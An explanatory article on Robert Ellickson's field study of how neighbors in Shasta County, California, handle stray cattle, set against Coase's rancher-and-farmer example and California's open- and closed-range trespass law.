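# Cattle trespass and neighborly norms in Shasta County, California

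## What was the Shasta County study, and what did it set out to test?

In the summer of 1982 Robert Ellickson, a law professor then at Stanford, went to Shasta County in northern California to find out how rural neighbors deal with cattle that stray onto other people's land. He found that they settled disputes over stray cattle by shared rules of neighborly conduct. Trespass law varied within the county, with no apparent effect on how neighbors handled these disputes.

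Ellickson (1986), in *Of Coase and Cattle*, presented the study as a field test of a famous hypothetical conflict between a rancher and the farmer next door. The economist Ronald Coase had used the example in 1960 to ask whether it matters which of the two the law holds responsible for damage by the cattle.

### Coase's farmer and rancher

Economists before Coase usually treated a harm of this kind as something one party does to another. If a factory's smoke dirtied the neighborhood, they wanted the factory to pay for the damage, pay a tax or move. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that preventing the harm to one party harms the other. Cattle harm the farmer, but keeping them away harms the rancher, and society has to decide how much meat to give up for how many crops.

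In Coase's example, a rancher keeps steers beside a farmer's unfenced field. The crop sells for $1 a ton, and fencing the field costs $9 a year. One steer destroys 1 ton a year, two destroy 3 tons, three destroy 6, and four destroy 10. With four steers, the fence is cheaper than the $10 of crop damage, so the herd need never cost more than $9 a year.

| Steers | Crop loss per year | Crop loss or fence, whichever is cheaper | Cost added by the last steer |
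|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| 2 | $3 | $3 | $2 |
| 3 | $6 | $6 | $3 |
| 4 | $10 | $9 | $3 |

If the law makes the rancher liable, going from two steers to three adds $3 to the damages he owes, so he buys the third steer only if it earns him more than that. If he is not liable, the farmer bears the $3 crop loss and will pay up to $3 to have the third steer gone. Giving up that payment to keep the steer is the same to the rancher as paying $3 in damages, so he makes the same decision under either rule.

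Coase did not specify the value of a steer. If each steer is worth $2.50 after every cost except crop damage, and the pasture can carry three, a rancher who is liable for the damage keeps only two, because a third would earn $2.50 and cost him $3. A rancher who is not liable starts with three, and the farmer offers him between $2.50 and $3 to get rid of one. The farmer would pay at most $2 for the removal of the second steer, and the rancher would want at least $2.50, so the bargaining stops at a herd of two, the same size as under liability.

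The liability rule likewise changes who pays for the fence, but not whether it is built. Suppose each steer is worth $4 and the pasture can carry four. A liable rancher keeps all four and pays $9 for a fence to avoid $10 in damages. A rancher who is not liable also keeps all four, but the farmer pays the $9 to save $10 worth of crops.

Sometimes the best bargain between a rancher and a farmer is for the farmer to leave a plot uncultivated. Coase imagined a plot that yields $12 of crops and costs $10 to cultivate, leaving the farmer $2 a year. If cattle would do $3 of damage there and the rancher is liable for it, both gain if the rancher pays the farmer between $2 and $3 not to cultivate the plot.

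According to the Coase theorem, if bargaining were costless, the rule on who is liable for a harm would not change how resources such as herds, fences and fields are used. The rule would still determine whether the farmer or the rancher in Coase's example ends up richer.

Coase called the assumption that bargaining is costless "very unrealistic" and listed what a real bargain takes: finding the other party, making an offer, negotiating, drawing up a contract and checking that the other side keeps to it. These are transaction costs, and for Ellickson's purposes they also include the cost of learning what the law is. If they exceed the gains from a bargain, the parties don't bargain around the law, and the choice of liability rule does affect how many cattle graze and how much corn grows.

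The size of these costs is an empirical question, but according to Ellickson, several of Coase's colleagues at the University of Chicago assumed in the 1960s that they are trivial when only two parties are involved. One of them, Harold Demsetz, thought they would seem negligible between a baseball player and his club. By the 1980s most of the field had retreated from this view, because two parties who can deal only with each other may bluff and hold out until the gain from a deal is gone. Still, two neighbors with a common boundary are about as favorable a case for low transaction costs as one could find, so they are a good test of the assumption.

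### Two explanations for a law that changes nothing

Ellickson described how people would behave if Coase's example were literally true. They would look to the law to learn who had which rights, and would treat that law as fixed. They would enforce their rights against every violation, however small, because doing so would take no money or effort. Neighbors would settle each matter between them separately. If the county changed the liability rule, herds and fences would stay as they were, but payments between neighbors would change to match the new rule.

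If bargaining is difficult and ranchers follow the law, a new rule on cattle trespass should lead them to keep smaller herds, build better fences or watch their animals more closely.

As the Coase theorem predicts, Ellickson found that a change in the rule did not affect the quality of the fences between ranches and farms. But he did not find neighbors bargaining around the law. He called the theorem's explanation "exactly backward," arguing that the law had no effect because transaction costs were high. Legal rules are expensive to learn and enforce, losing a few mouthfuls of grass is a minor irritation, and neighbors who expect to deal with each other for years have other ways to keep each other in line.

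Those other means are norms, here meaning rules of behavior that people enforce on one another socially, without the state. Coase's example doesn't include them. His farmer and rancher can bargain for any arrangement they like, but Coase held that the law must first establish who has which right, since otherwise they have nothing to trade.

This rests on an older assumption called legal centralism, the view that the state is the main or only source of the rules and entitlements people live by. The view is usually traced to the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people with no sovereign over them live in a condition of war, and that their promises are worth little because nobody can make anyone keep them. Modern legal scholars rarely go that far, but Ellickson said that an influential 1972 article by Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed, on the forms that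 legal protection of a right can take, treats the state as the sole source of entitlements.

Scholars in the "law and society" movement, most of them closer to sociology than to economics, had long doubted this. They had asked people how they handled disputes. Stewart Macaulay interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers in Wisconsin about broken contracts, and H. Laurence Ross studied how insurance adjusters settle car accident claims. Ellickson came from the economic side but borrowed the law and society scholars' methods. He admitted to a "disloyal suspicion" that they would have done better at predicting what he found.

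### The law of straying cattle

Shasta County suited the test because both of Coase's liability rules were in force there, on different pieces of land.

Under the older rule, which comes from English common law, livestock owners must pay for the damage their trespassing animals do, whether or not the owners were careless. Lawyers call this strict liability.

California began with the opposite rule. In 1850, just after statehood, the legislature allowed the victim of a trespassing animal to recover damages only if a "lawful fence" protected his land, so it fell to farmers to fence cattle out. Ranchers at that time moved large herds freely across the state (KVPR 2025), and before barbed wire a fence was prohibitively expensive. Ellickson collected estimates that fencing cost $300 to $600 a mile in the 1850s, not far below an average family's annual income. He thought the rule probably made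 economic sense at the time because fields were few and cattle were everywhere, which made it cheaper to fence the fields. A farmer could also build a fence on his own, whereas ranchers whose herds mingled would have had to organize first.

As farming spread, the legislature began to reverse the rule for particular counties. KVPR credits one such measure, the "No Fence" law of 1874, with much of the later growth of Central Valley agriculture. By the early twentieth century the exceptions were becoming more common than the rule, and the Estray Act of 1915 (an estray is a stray animal) restored the English rule for most of California. The legislature left out Shasta and five other thinly settled northern counties where letting cattle roam was still a strong tradition.

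In 1945, the legislature passed two amendments for Shasta alone. They brought a farming district just south of Redding, the county seat, under the English rule and gave the county's elected Board of Supervisors the power to do the same elsewhere by declaring that an area was no longer "devoted chiefly to grazing". No other county in the state had this power for the next 29 years. The board used it often, and a 1981 county map showed 28 separate areas that the board had closed.

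Local people call the two regimes open range and closed range. In closed range a cattle owner is strictly liable for damage by trespassing cattle. In open range he is generally not liable for unintended trespass on land that lacks a lawful fence, even if he was negligent. The terms describe only the law, and most ranchers in the county's open range kept their herds behind fences.

Even in open range, an owner is liable for some of the damage his animals do. He must pay for damage by goats, swine and vicious dogs anywhere in the county. He must also pay if his cattle break through or jump over a lawful fence that entirely encloses the victim's land, or if he meant them to trespass, for instance by herding them across a neighbor's unfenced pasture. Some court decisions also treat a trespass as intentional if the owner leaves his animals where they are substantially certain to wander onto a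 neighbor's land.

Where the law favors the victim, he can sue for damages and, if the trespasses continue, ask a court to forbid them. He can also seize the animals as security for the cost of feeding them, if he gives the state proper notice.

The main provisions read today much as they did in 1982. A wire fence is lawful if it has three tight strands of barbed wire, on posts no more than 16½ feet apart, with one strand at least four feet off the ground. Ellickson quoted this standard, and it was still current in August 2026, according to Public.Law's *Food and Agricultural Code section 17121*. All of Shasta County outside the farming district south of Redding is still grazing land by statute, except where the board has closed the range, according to Public.Law's *CA Food & Agric Code Section 17123*. The board still has the power to close the range under FindLaw's *Food and Agricultural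 Code § 17127*. The amendment noted in Justia's *Food and Agricultural Code Section 17127* (2011) dates from 1974, eight years before the interviews, and Ellickson explains that it extended the same power to neighboring Trinity County. The fence acts of 1850 and 1859 also remain in force for most of Shasta, except as to goats and swine, according to Counsel Stack's *Food and Agricultural Code § 17128* (2026).

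The board can redraw the boundaries between open and closed range by ordinance, without any change to the state code. Kirkby's *ClosedRange* provides a digital version of the paper map from Ellickson's day and includes the number of each closing ordinance. Open range still exists in this part of California. In 2005, a state appeal court rejected a Plumas County landowner's argument that an ordinance allowing a neighbor's livestock to graze on his land took his property unconstitutionally, according to the planning newsletter CP&DR (2005).

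### The county and its people

Redding stands where the Sacramento River leaves the mountains at the northern end of California's Central Valley. Ellickson studied the area to the northeast, which climbs from grassy plains at 500 feet, through foothills of oak, pine and brush, to conifer forest above 3,500 feet. Little rain falls there between mid-May and November. The average July high in Redding is 98 degrees, and by midsummer unirrigated grassland is almost worthless as pasture. Every rancher therefore needs another source of summer feed, and his choice strongly affects how often his cattle stray onto other people's land.

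The ranchers Ellickson labeled traditionalists sent their cattle up to the mountains. They leased forest from timber companies or the federal government and let the herd roam, unfenced and mostly untended, until they gathered it in mid-October. Meadows are scarce in the forest, so a herd of only 100 animals might need a leasehold as large as the city of San Francisco. Fencing that much land would never be worth the cost. When the weather turned cold or the creeks dried up, the cattle drifted downhill toward the hay fields and gardens of the foothills.

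Modernists kept their herds behind fences all year and irrigated pasture for summer feed. An acre of irrigated pasture feeds a cow and calf for a summer, so a rancher who could water about a tenth of his land didn't need to graze cattle in the mountains. Modernists tended to be younger, with more formal education, and were more active in the county Cattlemen's Association. Some of them thought the traditionalists were primitive, while the traditionalists saw themselves as the real cattlemen. The labels are rough, and Ellickson met ranchers who ran a modern operation but still leased forest in summer. Neither way of ranching made much money, as ranchland returned one or two percent of its market value a year.

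Cattle were the county's main farm product, and range livestock still leads, according to UC Cooperative Extension's *Livestock & Range Management*. Crop farmers were few, and harvested crops, mostly hay for animals, took up one percent of the land. The setting in Coase's example, a pasture beside a field of crops, was therefore rare in Shasta County. Ellickson did not think this weakened the test, because Coase's reasoning does not depend on how the neighbor uses his land.

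Ranchette owners were far more numerous. Their rural home lots usually ran from 5 to 40 acres. Many were retirees or younger people from California's big cities. They lived in mobile homes or houses they had built themselves and perhaps kept a horse or a few cows as a hobby, but did not farm for a living. They were arriving fast, and the county's population rose from 78,000 in 1970 to 116,000 in 1980, a 49 percent increase, compared with 18.5 percent for the whole state. On 24 square miles of foothill land in the study area, the number of parcels doubled between 1972 and 1982.

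A few ranching families had been in Shasta County for generations, but it was not a settled community where everyone's families had long known each other. In 1981 the county had the highest divorce rate in California, and its unemployment rate in 1980 was twice the state's. Someone who thought informal rules survive only in old and stable communities would not have expected to find them there.

### How Ellickson gathered the evidence

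Ellickson looked briefly at half a dozen places in California before settling on Shasta. Within the county he chose the area around two hamlets, Round Mountain and Oak Run, because he could study both an actual change in the law and a proposed one there. The board had closed 56 square miles around Round Mountain in 1973, and in February 1982, a few months before most of his interviews, it had rejected a petition to close the range around Oak Run.

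This let him test whether the same people behaved differently before and after the 1973 closure, and whether people on the closed side of the boundary behaved differently from those on the open side.

The second comparison works only if the two sides of the boundary did not already differ in some way that could explain a contrast in behavior. Ellickson therefore concentrated on the southern edge of the closed area, a straight eight-mile line that runs from foothills at 2,100 feet to mountain forest at 4,400. None of the people who drafted the closure petition lived near it. He judged that nobody had drawn it to fit the land or the neighbors, and he treated it as close to random. The southern edge was also more settled than the other three, so there were more neighbors who might have disputes.

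He conducted 73 interviews, most of them that summer. Twenty-eight were with landowners: 11 cattle ranchers, 4 farmers (who mainly grew feed for livestock) and 13 ranchette owners. Eleven of the 28 owned land inside the closed area, ten owned land outside it but within three miles of the southern boundary, and three owned land on both sides. He interviewed 20 of the landowners in person, usually for an hour and a half or more, and the other eight by telephone.

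Fifty interviews were with what he called specialists, people whose work involved stray cattle or the resulting disputes. They included four judges, six Redding attorneys, eight insurance adjusters and salesmen, five directors of the Cattlemen's Association and eleven county officials, among them the animal control officer. Five people counted as both landowners and specialists, so the total is 73, not 78.

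Ellickson used no standard questionnaire, partly because he feared one would make people uneasy. He took notes by hand and used false names in print for everyone except public figures. He interviewed a small, hand-picked group of landowners, seeking out people who had owned cattle, suffered trespasses or fought over closures.

To check what they told him, he relied on the specialists and on two kinds of public record, court files and aerial photographs. The local courts did not index cases by subject, so he asked judges and clerks which cattle cases they remembered, looked up likely names in the indexes of plaintiffs and defendants, and read every complaint from recent eleven-month periods in the lowest courts. Federal agencies had photographed the area in October 1973, two months before the Round Mountain closure, and in August 1980, almost seven years after it. The photographs were taken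 from too high up to show fences or single animals, but they showed buildings and cultivated fields, so he could compare land use on each side of the line before and after the closure.

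## What do neighbors do when cattle stray?

Almost everyone in the hills northeast of Redding had found other people's animals on their land. Every landowner Ellickson interviewed, including ranchette owners, could describe at least one such incident. Hay farmers expected them often, because they grew what cattle like best. One hay farmer, Phil Ritchie, named six neighbors whose cattle had come into his fields in recent years. Owners of big ranches had many miles of aging fence and could not keep all of it tight, so a rancher gathering his herd in spring was not surprised to find a few cattle with a neighbor's brand.

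Most stray cattle did nothing but eat grass. A grown Hereford cow needs roughly 30 pounds of feed a day, and landowners considered this loss trivial as long as the owner took the animal away within a day or two. But some cattle got into vegetable gardens and damaged fences, and a herd from the mountains once broke the windows of a house that a ranchette owner was building and fouled the creek. People feared bulls most, because they weigh nearly twice as much as cows and have worse tempers. A rancher and a ranchette owner each told of barely escaping a goring while trying to corral one. Cow owners also worried that a stray bull of poor pedigree would sire their next calves, though none of them reported losing money that way.

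### The phone call and the apology

A good neighbor who finds a stray telephones its owner. People regard the call as a service, not a complaint, because the loose animal is valuable (a 600-pound yearling sold for about $375 at the local auction in 1982). The caller also helps catch the animal. The owner should come for it quickly, with a truck if necessary, apologize, and thank the caller. Two ranching families near Oak Run, the Mortons and the Shellworths, had especially good reputations for doing this.

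If the damage is minor, the victim lumps it, meaning he absorbs the loss and asks for nothing. Ranchers also absorb the cost of feeding a stray. A rancher who recognizes the brand on a strange animal in his herd usually tells its owner, but separating one animal from a herd takes work, so the two often agree to leave it there until the next roundup, which may be months away. By then it may have eaten $10 to $100 worth of feed. The largest ranchers in the area said they had never charged anyone for this feed or been charged for it. Even ranchers who knew the law entitled them to payment almost never asked for it.

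A rancher who can't tell who owns a stray takes it with his next load to the auction yard at Cottonwood, south of Redding, and leaves it for the state's Brand Inspector, who traces the owner. The inspector, Bruce Jordan, estimated that ranchers dropped off about 300 strays a year, typically without seeking compensation.

Deer and elk help explain why people put up with these losses. Thousands migrate through the area in late winter and early spring, and they jump cattle fences easily. One rancher expected to find 30 to 40 deer in his hayfield every winter night. John Woodbury, a hay farmer who suffered more than most from stray cattle, said deer and elk had eaten more of his alfalfa than the cattle had. People who live with this come to see a little missing grass as a normal part of country life.

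Most residents also expect their own animals to trespass some day. Even ranchette owners with no livestock usually keep dogs, which can harass or kill a neighbor's animals. Suppose two ranchers each lose $50 worth of grass in a year to the other's cattle. If both insist on payment, each pays $50 and receives $50. They would end up in the same position if they both absorbed their losses, and they wouldn't have to spend time arguing over the bill.

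### An owner answers for his animals

Despite lumping, the main norm in trespass cases is that an owner of livestock is responsible for what his animals do. Ellickson found that all but a few residents accepted this norm. Most cattlemen thought that a rancher should keep his animals out of a neighbor's grass in open range as much as in closed, and they explained this in moral terms. One of them, Marty Fancher, said, "Suppose I sat down [uninvited] to a dinner your wife had cooked." Pete Schultz, a rancher and attorney, thought a cattleman was "morally obligated to fence" to protect a neighbor's crops, even in open range.

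A rancher who wrongly believed that he was liable in open range might take this view simply to stay out of court, so it matters what ranchers knew about the law. They were well informed on the main point, which was the kind of range they lived in. When Ellickson asked 25 landowners, 21 answered correctly, including two who knew that they owned land in both kinds. One was wrong, one was partly wrong, and two did not know.

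He thought this score was probably higher than it would be elsewhere, because the fight over closing the range at Oak Run had ended only months before. The postmaster and the owner of the general store there guessed that about 80 percent of local adults had noticed it. Only three of the 11 landowners he asked had known which range their land was in when they bought it.

Landowners thought that the owner of a trespassing animal always has to pay in closed range and never in open range. They were right about closed range, but in open range they overlooked the exceptions for intended trespass, lawful fences and animals such as goats. Even the two most sophisticated open-range ranchers Ellickson met did not know about the lawful-fence exception. At the time, a rancher named Frank Ellis was deliberately driving his herds across his neighbors' unfenced land, and none of the people interviewed thought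 he might be exceeding his rights.

All of these mistakes favor the cattle owner. Ranchers believed that the law in open range excused them even more than it did, yet most still held that a man must control his cattle. Fear of liability for trespass therefore can't explain their norm there.

Judges, attorneys and insurance adjusters, whom Ellickson expected to know the law, knew less than the landowners on two points. They generally thought, wrongly, that a cattle owner in closed range has to pay only if he was careless. They seem to have assumed that carelessness, the usual test in American accident law, applied here too. They also knew almost nothing about where the closed areas were. Of two lawyers who lived in the countryside and raised livestock on the side, one named the wrong kind of range for his own home. The other did not know which areas were open or closed and did not care, because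 he would fence his land in any case.

The four adjusters who settled trespass claims in the county were no better informed about closed range. One thought the whole county was closed range. Another believed "closed range" just meant places with fences, and said fences changed too fast to be worth following. The other two could guess where to find a closed-range map, but implied they would settle a claim without looking at it.

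Ellickson attributed this ignorance to a lack of practice, since trespass claims almost never reached these people. The two best-informed people he found were Jordan and the county's Animal Control Officer, Brad Bogue, who dealt with strays almost every day and owned copies of the range map and the statutes. Neither had legal training, and neither knew the court decisions that make an owner liable for intentional trespass in open range.

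### Mental accounts

Lumping works out badly for a farmer with few animals whose neighbor's cattle keep straying onto his land. Under local norms he should still put up with each small loss, but he keeps what Ellickson called a mental account, a rough tally of favors and harms across all his dealings with that neighbor. If he comes out too far behind, he may do something about it.

This is possible because rural neighbors deal with each other in many ways and expect to keep doing so for years. They share water supplies, repair common fences, help with the controlled fires that clear brush, staff the volunteer fire department and meet at social events. Few people live there, so each neighbor matters more than he would in a city. A farmer who has lost hay to a rancher's cattle may owe the same rancher something over water, and as long as the total is roughly even, neither has a grievance.

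People prefer to settle these accounts in kind. Ellickson explained that if your goat eats a neighbor's tomatoes, the neighborly thing is to help replant them, because paying cash would be cold and impersonal. When Kevin O'Hara's cattle went through a gap in a fence and destroyed less than $100 worth of a neighbor's corn, he offered to pay and had to work hard to get the neighbor to take the money. O'Hara said he "felt responsible" and would have felt the same whether the land was in open or closed range.

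Cattlemen could also disapprove when one of their own paid damages. Bob Bosworth was president of the county Cattlemen's Association in 1982. Decades earlier, his father had agreed to pay for a trespass in a closed-range area just south of the county, and other ranchers scolded him for setting a bad precedent. Bosworth could not recall any other case in which an owner had paid for a trespass out of his own pocket.

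Larry Brennan, a part-time horse breeder, had bought seven tons of hay and stacked it on an unfenced part of his 50-acre ranchette, in open range. Ellis's loose cattle ate nearly all of it, a loss Brennan put at between $300 and $500. Ellis told him to come and take some hay from Ellis's barn. Brennan declined, partly because he blamed himself for leaving the hay unfenced, and partly because he would rather have Ellis in his debt than be in debt to Ellis. He thought this would give him more influence over what Ellis did next. He did not know that he also had a strong legal claim, because Ellis's trespass had been intentional.

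A credit of this kind is useful only if the debtor stays around and cares what his neighbors think. Ellis didn't care, and he left the county in May 1982, the year his banks seized his cattle, so Brennan lost whatever Ellis still owed him.

### Getting even without the law

Ellickson ranked the responses to an owner who does not control his animals or settle his accounts, from mildest to most serious. The mildest is self-help, meaning sanctions that the wronged person applies directly. He may next complain to county officials, then ask for money without a lawyer, and finally make a formal legal claim. Residents thought the right response was usually just enough self-help to "get even".

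The mildest self-help is gossip. In *The Irrelevance of Law*, a Reason review of Ellickson's 1991 book on Shasta County, *Order Without Law*, David Friedman describes it as true gossip that a rancher is not behaving like a neighbor. Ranching families who had been in the county for generations and planned to stay had the most to lose from it. A rancher who was slow or rude about fetching a stray might permanently damage the family name. One man said he had deliberately spread word about a traditionalist who had been "impolite" when collecting some mountain cattle, and that he got an apology.

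Gossip did not work on everyone. Traditionalists were generally less careful about the norms than modernists, perhaps because they had fewer and shorter dealings with the people whose land their mountain cattle wandered onto. Ellis didn't care about his reputation among the ranchette owners. They guessed that a man with so many cattle would at least want the respect of other big ranchers, so they reported him to the directors of the Cattlemen's Association, but he didn't care what the directors thought either. Bosworth attributed this to Ellis not having been in the county long enough, since he had arrived in about 1973.

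In *Beastly Neighbors*, her 1993 review of Ellickson's book, the anthropologist Yngvesson called his evidence on gossip anecdotal. It consists of remarks that people in the area "gossip all the time" and a few reports by gossips about themselves. She also complained that he never asked whether gossip works as his informants believed. Her criticism is fair, because one apology is little evidence that gossip usually changes an offender's behavior, and gossip failed in Ellis's case, the one Ellickson followed most closely.

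When gossip fails, a victim may drive the animals to a place where they are very inconvenient for their owner to fetch. Two landowners admitted doing this. It is unclear how far a victim can legally go. Ellickson cited an 1836 New Hampshire case in which a landowner who drove a flock three miles away had to pay for eight sheep that died, and an 1890 Texas case in which driving cattle three or four miles was no crime. The state Bureau of Livestock Identification's *Helpful Laws & Their Definitions Regarding Animals* classes driving cattle off their range without the owner's consent as grand theft, but that description fits rustling better than a landowner clearing strays from his own property.

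The next step is to threaten the animal's life. Six landowners volunteered that they had told an owner they would kill an animal if it came back. Ellickson found them no less civilized than the others. Their threats were credible because people in the county thought that a victim of repeated trespasses was justified in killing or injuring the animal, especially if he had given a warning. Ellickson learned the names of two people who had shot trespassing cattle. Another landowner had run an uncooperative neighbor's steer into a fence. One rancher told a senior law enforcement official that he wanted to castrate a bull that kept invading his land. The official answered that he "would have deaf ears", and the rancher said that he then castrated the bull.

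Some residents dealt with Ellis's herds by stealing from them. A man in Oak Run suggested that Ellis print a T-shirt reading "Eat Ellis Beef. Everyone in Oak Run Does!"

Ellickson could not estimate how common violence was, and six threats from a hand-picked group of landowners do not give a rate for the county. But he was sure that fear of violence was one of the main things keeping order. One traditionalist said he responded to ranchette owners' complaints because he feared they would poison or shoot his stock. A rural judge said that a vicious animal was likely to "disappear" if its owner did not control it.

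Some of this self-help is criminal. In 1973, Michael Dunn, who lived on 23 acres in Mendocino County, found a neighbor's livestock eating his young fruit trees. He threw rocks to drive them away but never complained to their owner. Then he fired at them with a rifle and a shotgun, killing two colts and wounding a mare so badly that she had to be put down. A jury convicted him of maliciously harming another person's animals, and the trial judge put him on probation on condition that he serve six months in jail and pay for the damage.

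In *People v. Dunn* (1974), appeal judge Draper upheld Dunn's conviction. He approved the jury instruction that a landowner in Dunn's position could use reasonable force to drive the animals off, or could confine them and sue their owner for the damage and the cost of their keep. The jury did not have to weigh the owner's failure to confine his animals against Dunn's use of force. Dunn had also neither phoned nor warned the owner, although people in Shasta County expected both before a shooting.

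A person who shoots a trespassing cow can still be prosecuted under the California Penal Code's *Section 597* (2024), which makes it a crime to maliciously and intentionally kill or wound an animal. Prosecutors can charge the offense as a felony or as a misdemeanor, which carries a fine of up to $20,000 and up to a year in county jail. The people who threatened to kill cattle in 1982 did not necessarily know that doing so was a crime. Owners in Shasta County kept their cattle at home partly because they feared that a neighbor would illegally kill a stray.

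### Officials, claims and lawsuits

Longtime ranchers took pride in solving their own problems and went to officials only about rustlers. Ranchette owners were more willing to call the county, and most of the people who called Jordan and Bogue were ranchette owners with little experience of rural life. Bogue said that half of his callers already knew whose animal it was, so they probably thought the owner would be more likely to listen to an official than to them.

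The officials found the owner and asked him to collect his animal. If his cattle kept straying in closed range, the officials might mention that the county could seize them or prosecute him. Ellickson judged that these threats were bluffs. Between 1980 and 1982, the animal control office impounded only one head of cattle, which Bogue said had turned up within a block of the shelter. The district attorney from 1965 to 1979 could not remember any prosecution for cattle trespass on private land. The county prosecuted owners only when their animals endangered drivers, as in a case that followed 26 phone calls about cattle on the roads.

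In open range, officials could make a stronger threat, that the Board of Supervisors might close the range. Cattlemen believed a closure would greatly increase what they owed when a car hit one of their animals. So a knowledgeable victim called his county supervisor. In 1973, when mountain cattle were getting into his alfalfa, Woodbury called his supervisor, John Caton, dozens of times. Caton's predecessor, Norman Wagoner, used to gather an area's ranchers and advise them to pressure the offender if they wanted to keep their open range.

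Yngvesson took the officials' work as evidence that law and neighborliness in the county could not be separated. She argued that officials discouraged many victims from making claims by telling them about cattlemen's rights in open range. Ellickson's own account of Bogue partly supports her. When a ranchette owner in open range complained, Bogue explained the cattleman's rights, but he also found the cattleman and told him why it was in his interest to take better care of his herd. Disputes at this stage were no longer entirely outside the law, because the officials were using their legal powers as a threat, though they usually wanted the cattle owner to do what the norm already required.

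Few victims asked for money. Ellickson spoke to adjusters at the two insurance companies most likely to cover such losses, and their answers suggested fewer than ten trespass claims a year from the whole county. In a typical claim, a ranchette owner's horse had escaped and trampled a neighbor's shrubs. Homeowners and ranchette owners brought two or three claims a year against ranchers. An adjuster at the company that insured most of the county's ranchers could not recall a rancher making a single trespass claim in 20 years. One rancher told Ellickson that he had once paid a neighbor's bill for boarding strays, and that he considered it a "cheap move" for the neighbor to pursue payment.

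Lawsuits were rarer still, and in most years nobody in the county sued over trespassing livestock or the cost of boarding them. The small-claims files for 1980 at the court in Burney contained no such case, and the clerks there could not remember one in their four years on the job. At the Central Valley court, which also served the area, a civil clerk with 11 years' experience could not remember such a small claim either. Landowners saw this restraint as a virtue. Wagoner, himself a rancher, said, "Being good neighbors means no lawsuits." Another landowner said that only the lawyer makes money when people go to court. Half of those who spoke to Ellickson in this way owned land in closed range, where the legal rights they gave up by not suing were strongest.

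Yngvesson suggested, less flatteringly, that people may have absorbed their losses because they had few affordable alternatives. Criminal courts tend to dismiss quarrels between neighbors, which court staff often call "garbage" cases. In civil court, the filing fee and other costs could deter a ranchette owner with little money, particularly when he could win only a small amount.

This explanation is plausible for some ranchette owners, but it leaves much of the ranchers' behavior unexplained. Ranchers did not make claims on their neighbors' insurance either, though doing so required no lawyer or filing fee. The cost of going to court also cannot explain why O'Hara's neighbor had to be talked into taking money for his corn. Both explanations can be true, since a norm against suing is easier to keep when a lawsuit would hardly pay.

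### Two disputes that reached attorneys

Ellickson found only two trespass disputes around Oak Run and Round Mountain in which the victim had consulted an attorney. The first was between Tom Hailey and Curtis McCall. Hailey's family had owned a large tract of foothill forest near Oak Run for three generations. In about 1978 he found McCall's cattle on a partly fenced piece of it and suspected that McCall had let them in through a gate. McCall, who lived about a mile away, acted as if they had strayed. Then Hailey found a salt block on the land, which ranchers put out for their herds, and concluded that McCall had trespassed on purpose and lied about it. He took the salt block and went to an attorney, who advised him to ask for compensation. The two men agreed on a small payment without a lawsuit.

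The second dispute did go to court. Doug Heinz, a craftsman from southern California, moved with his family in 1978 to a 20-acre ranchette about a mile from Ellis's home ranch. He kept a few horses and cows behind a five-strand barbed-wire fence. Three or four times in 1979, several of Ellis's cattle jumped the fence or broke through it. Heinz telephoned, as a neighbor should. Ellis sent men who chased the cattle around the field until the animals were tired enough to coax out through the fence. The men damaged the fence and never repaired it.

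Heinz lost patience one snowy day when Ellis's men dropped hay for 200 cattle in his narrow driveway. The herd that gathered there frightened his small children. It included cows with new calves, which are easily alarmed. Heinz bought a shotgun and called the sheriff. According to Ellis, Heinz also began to talk about "dead cattle".

The next time cattle broke in, Heinz seized three of them and kept them for three months without telling Ellis. He later said he had meant to return them at Ellis's next roundup. He broke local custom by not calling the owner. Ellickson noted that Heinz had also put his legal claim at risk by failing to notify the authorities promptly.

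When Ellis learned where the animals were and asked for them, Heinz agreed to return them if Ellis paid for their feed. "You know I'm good for it," Ellis told him. Heinz let the cattle go and sent a bill. Ellis refused to pay and called Heinz "boy" whenever Heinz brought it up.

On January 8, 1981, Heinz filed a small claim for $750 to cover property damage, feed and boarding. Ellis, who kept an attorney on retainer, sued him eight days later. Ellis sought $11,500, mostly in punitive damages, for two cows he accused Heinz of shooting, and further compensation for the weight the three captive animals had lost. Heinz called the shooting charge "100 percent lies" and hired an attorney, who threatened to sue Ellis for malicious prosecution if he persisted. They settled in December. Ellis's insurance company paid Heinz $300 in damages and $100 toward his attorney's fees. By then Heinz was leading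 a campaign to close the range that Ellis used.

Both disputes arose in open range, but each victim had a good legal claim anyway, Hailey because McCall had trespassed on purpose and Heinz because the cattle had broken through what was apparently a lawful fence. Both victims had tried and failed to settle the matter themselves, both thought the other man was dishonest, and both ended up with some money.

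Ellickson gave most weight to the fact that none of the four men was well versed in the local norms. Other residents called them "bad apples" and "odd ducks". Hailey spent much of his time outside the county, and people considered him a recluse. McCall was a retired engineer who had arrived in the late 1970s, and the Haileys called him a "Texan", meaning an outsider without a neighbor's instincts.

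Yngvesson objected that Ellickson too readily accepted his informants' view of the quarrels as the work of misfits. This let him set the quarrels aside and describe everything else as cooperation. She thought that people like Heinz and Ellis were fighting over what the local order should be, and that established cattlemen strengthened their own standing by portraying such people as deviants.

Two disputes are too few to settle the question. The label is weak evidence because the residents who applied it may well have had these quarrels in mind. The men's histories are better evidence. Heinz and McCall had been in the county for only a few years, Ellis had been there for less than a decade, and Hailey was often away. Each pair of neighbors therefore had less of the long shared future that makes a mental account worth keeping. But many ranchette owners were just as new, and most of Heinz's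 neighbors put up with Ellis's cattle without going to a lawyer. At least eight of them built fences at their own expense to keep his animals out.

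## Who pays for the fence between two properties?

Ranchers in Shasta County fenced mainly to protect their own animals, whereas the fence in Coase's example serves only to keep the rancher's steers out of the farmer's crops. Predators, winter snow and poisonous plants such as larkspur can kill cattle that roam open country, rustlers can steal them, and a wandering cow may mate with a bull of worthless pedigree. Cattle also lose weight when they walk long distances, and a rancher can more easily give salt and other supplements to a herd that stays in one place. Dick Coombs, a rancher whom Ellickson considered a model of honor in the county, said that if you don't fence, "your neighbors get your cattle, and their cattle get your feed."

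A rancher with these reasons wants a good fence and will put one up whether or not the law makes him pay for trespasses, so a new law or a bargain with his neighbor would change little. This may partly explain Ellickson's finding that the liability rule did not affect the quality of fences. The neighbors still have to settle who pays for the fence.

### What a fence was worth

In 1982, fenced grazing land northeast of Redding rented for about $10 per animal unit month, and unfenced land for about $3. An animal unit month is the forage that a cow and her calf eat in a month. Because a rancher got the same quantity of forage either way, Ellickson took the $7 difference as a rough measure of how much ranchers valued the protection and control a fence gave them. The figure may be somewhat high, because some fenced pastures probably also had better grass, as cultivated pastures tend to.

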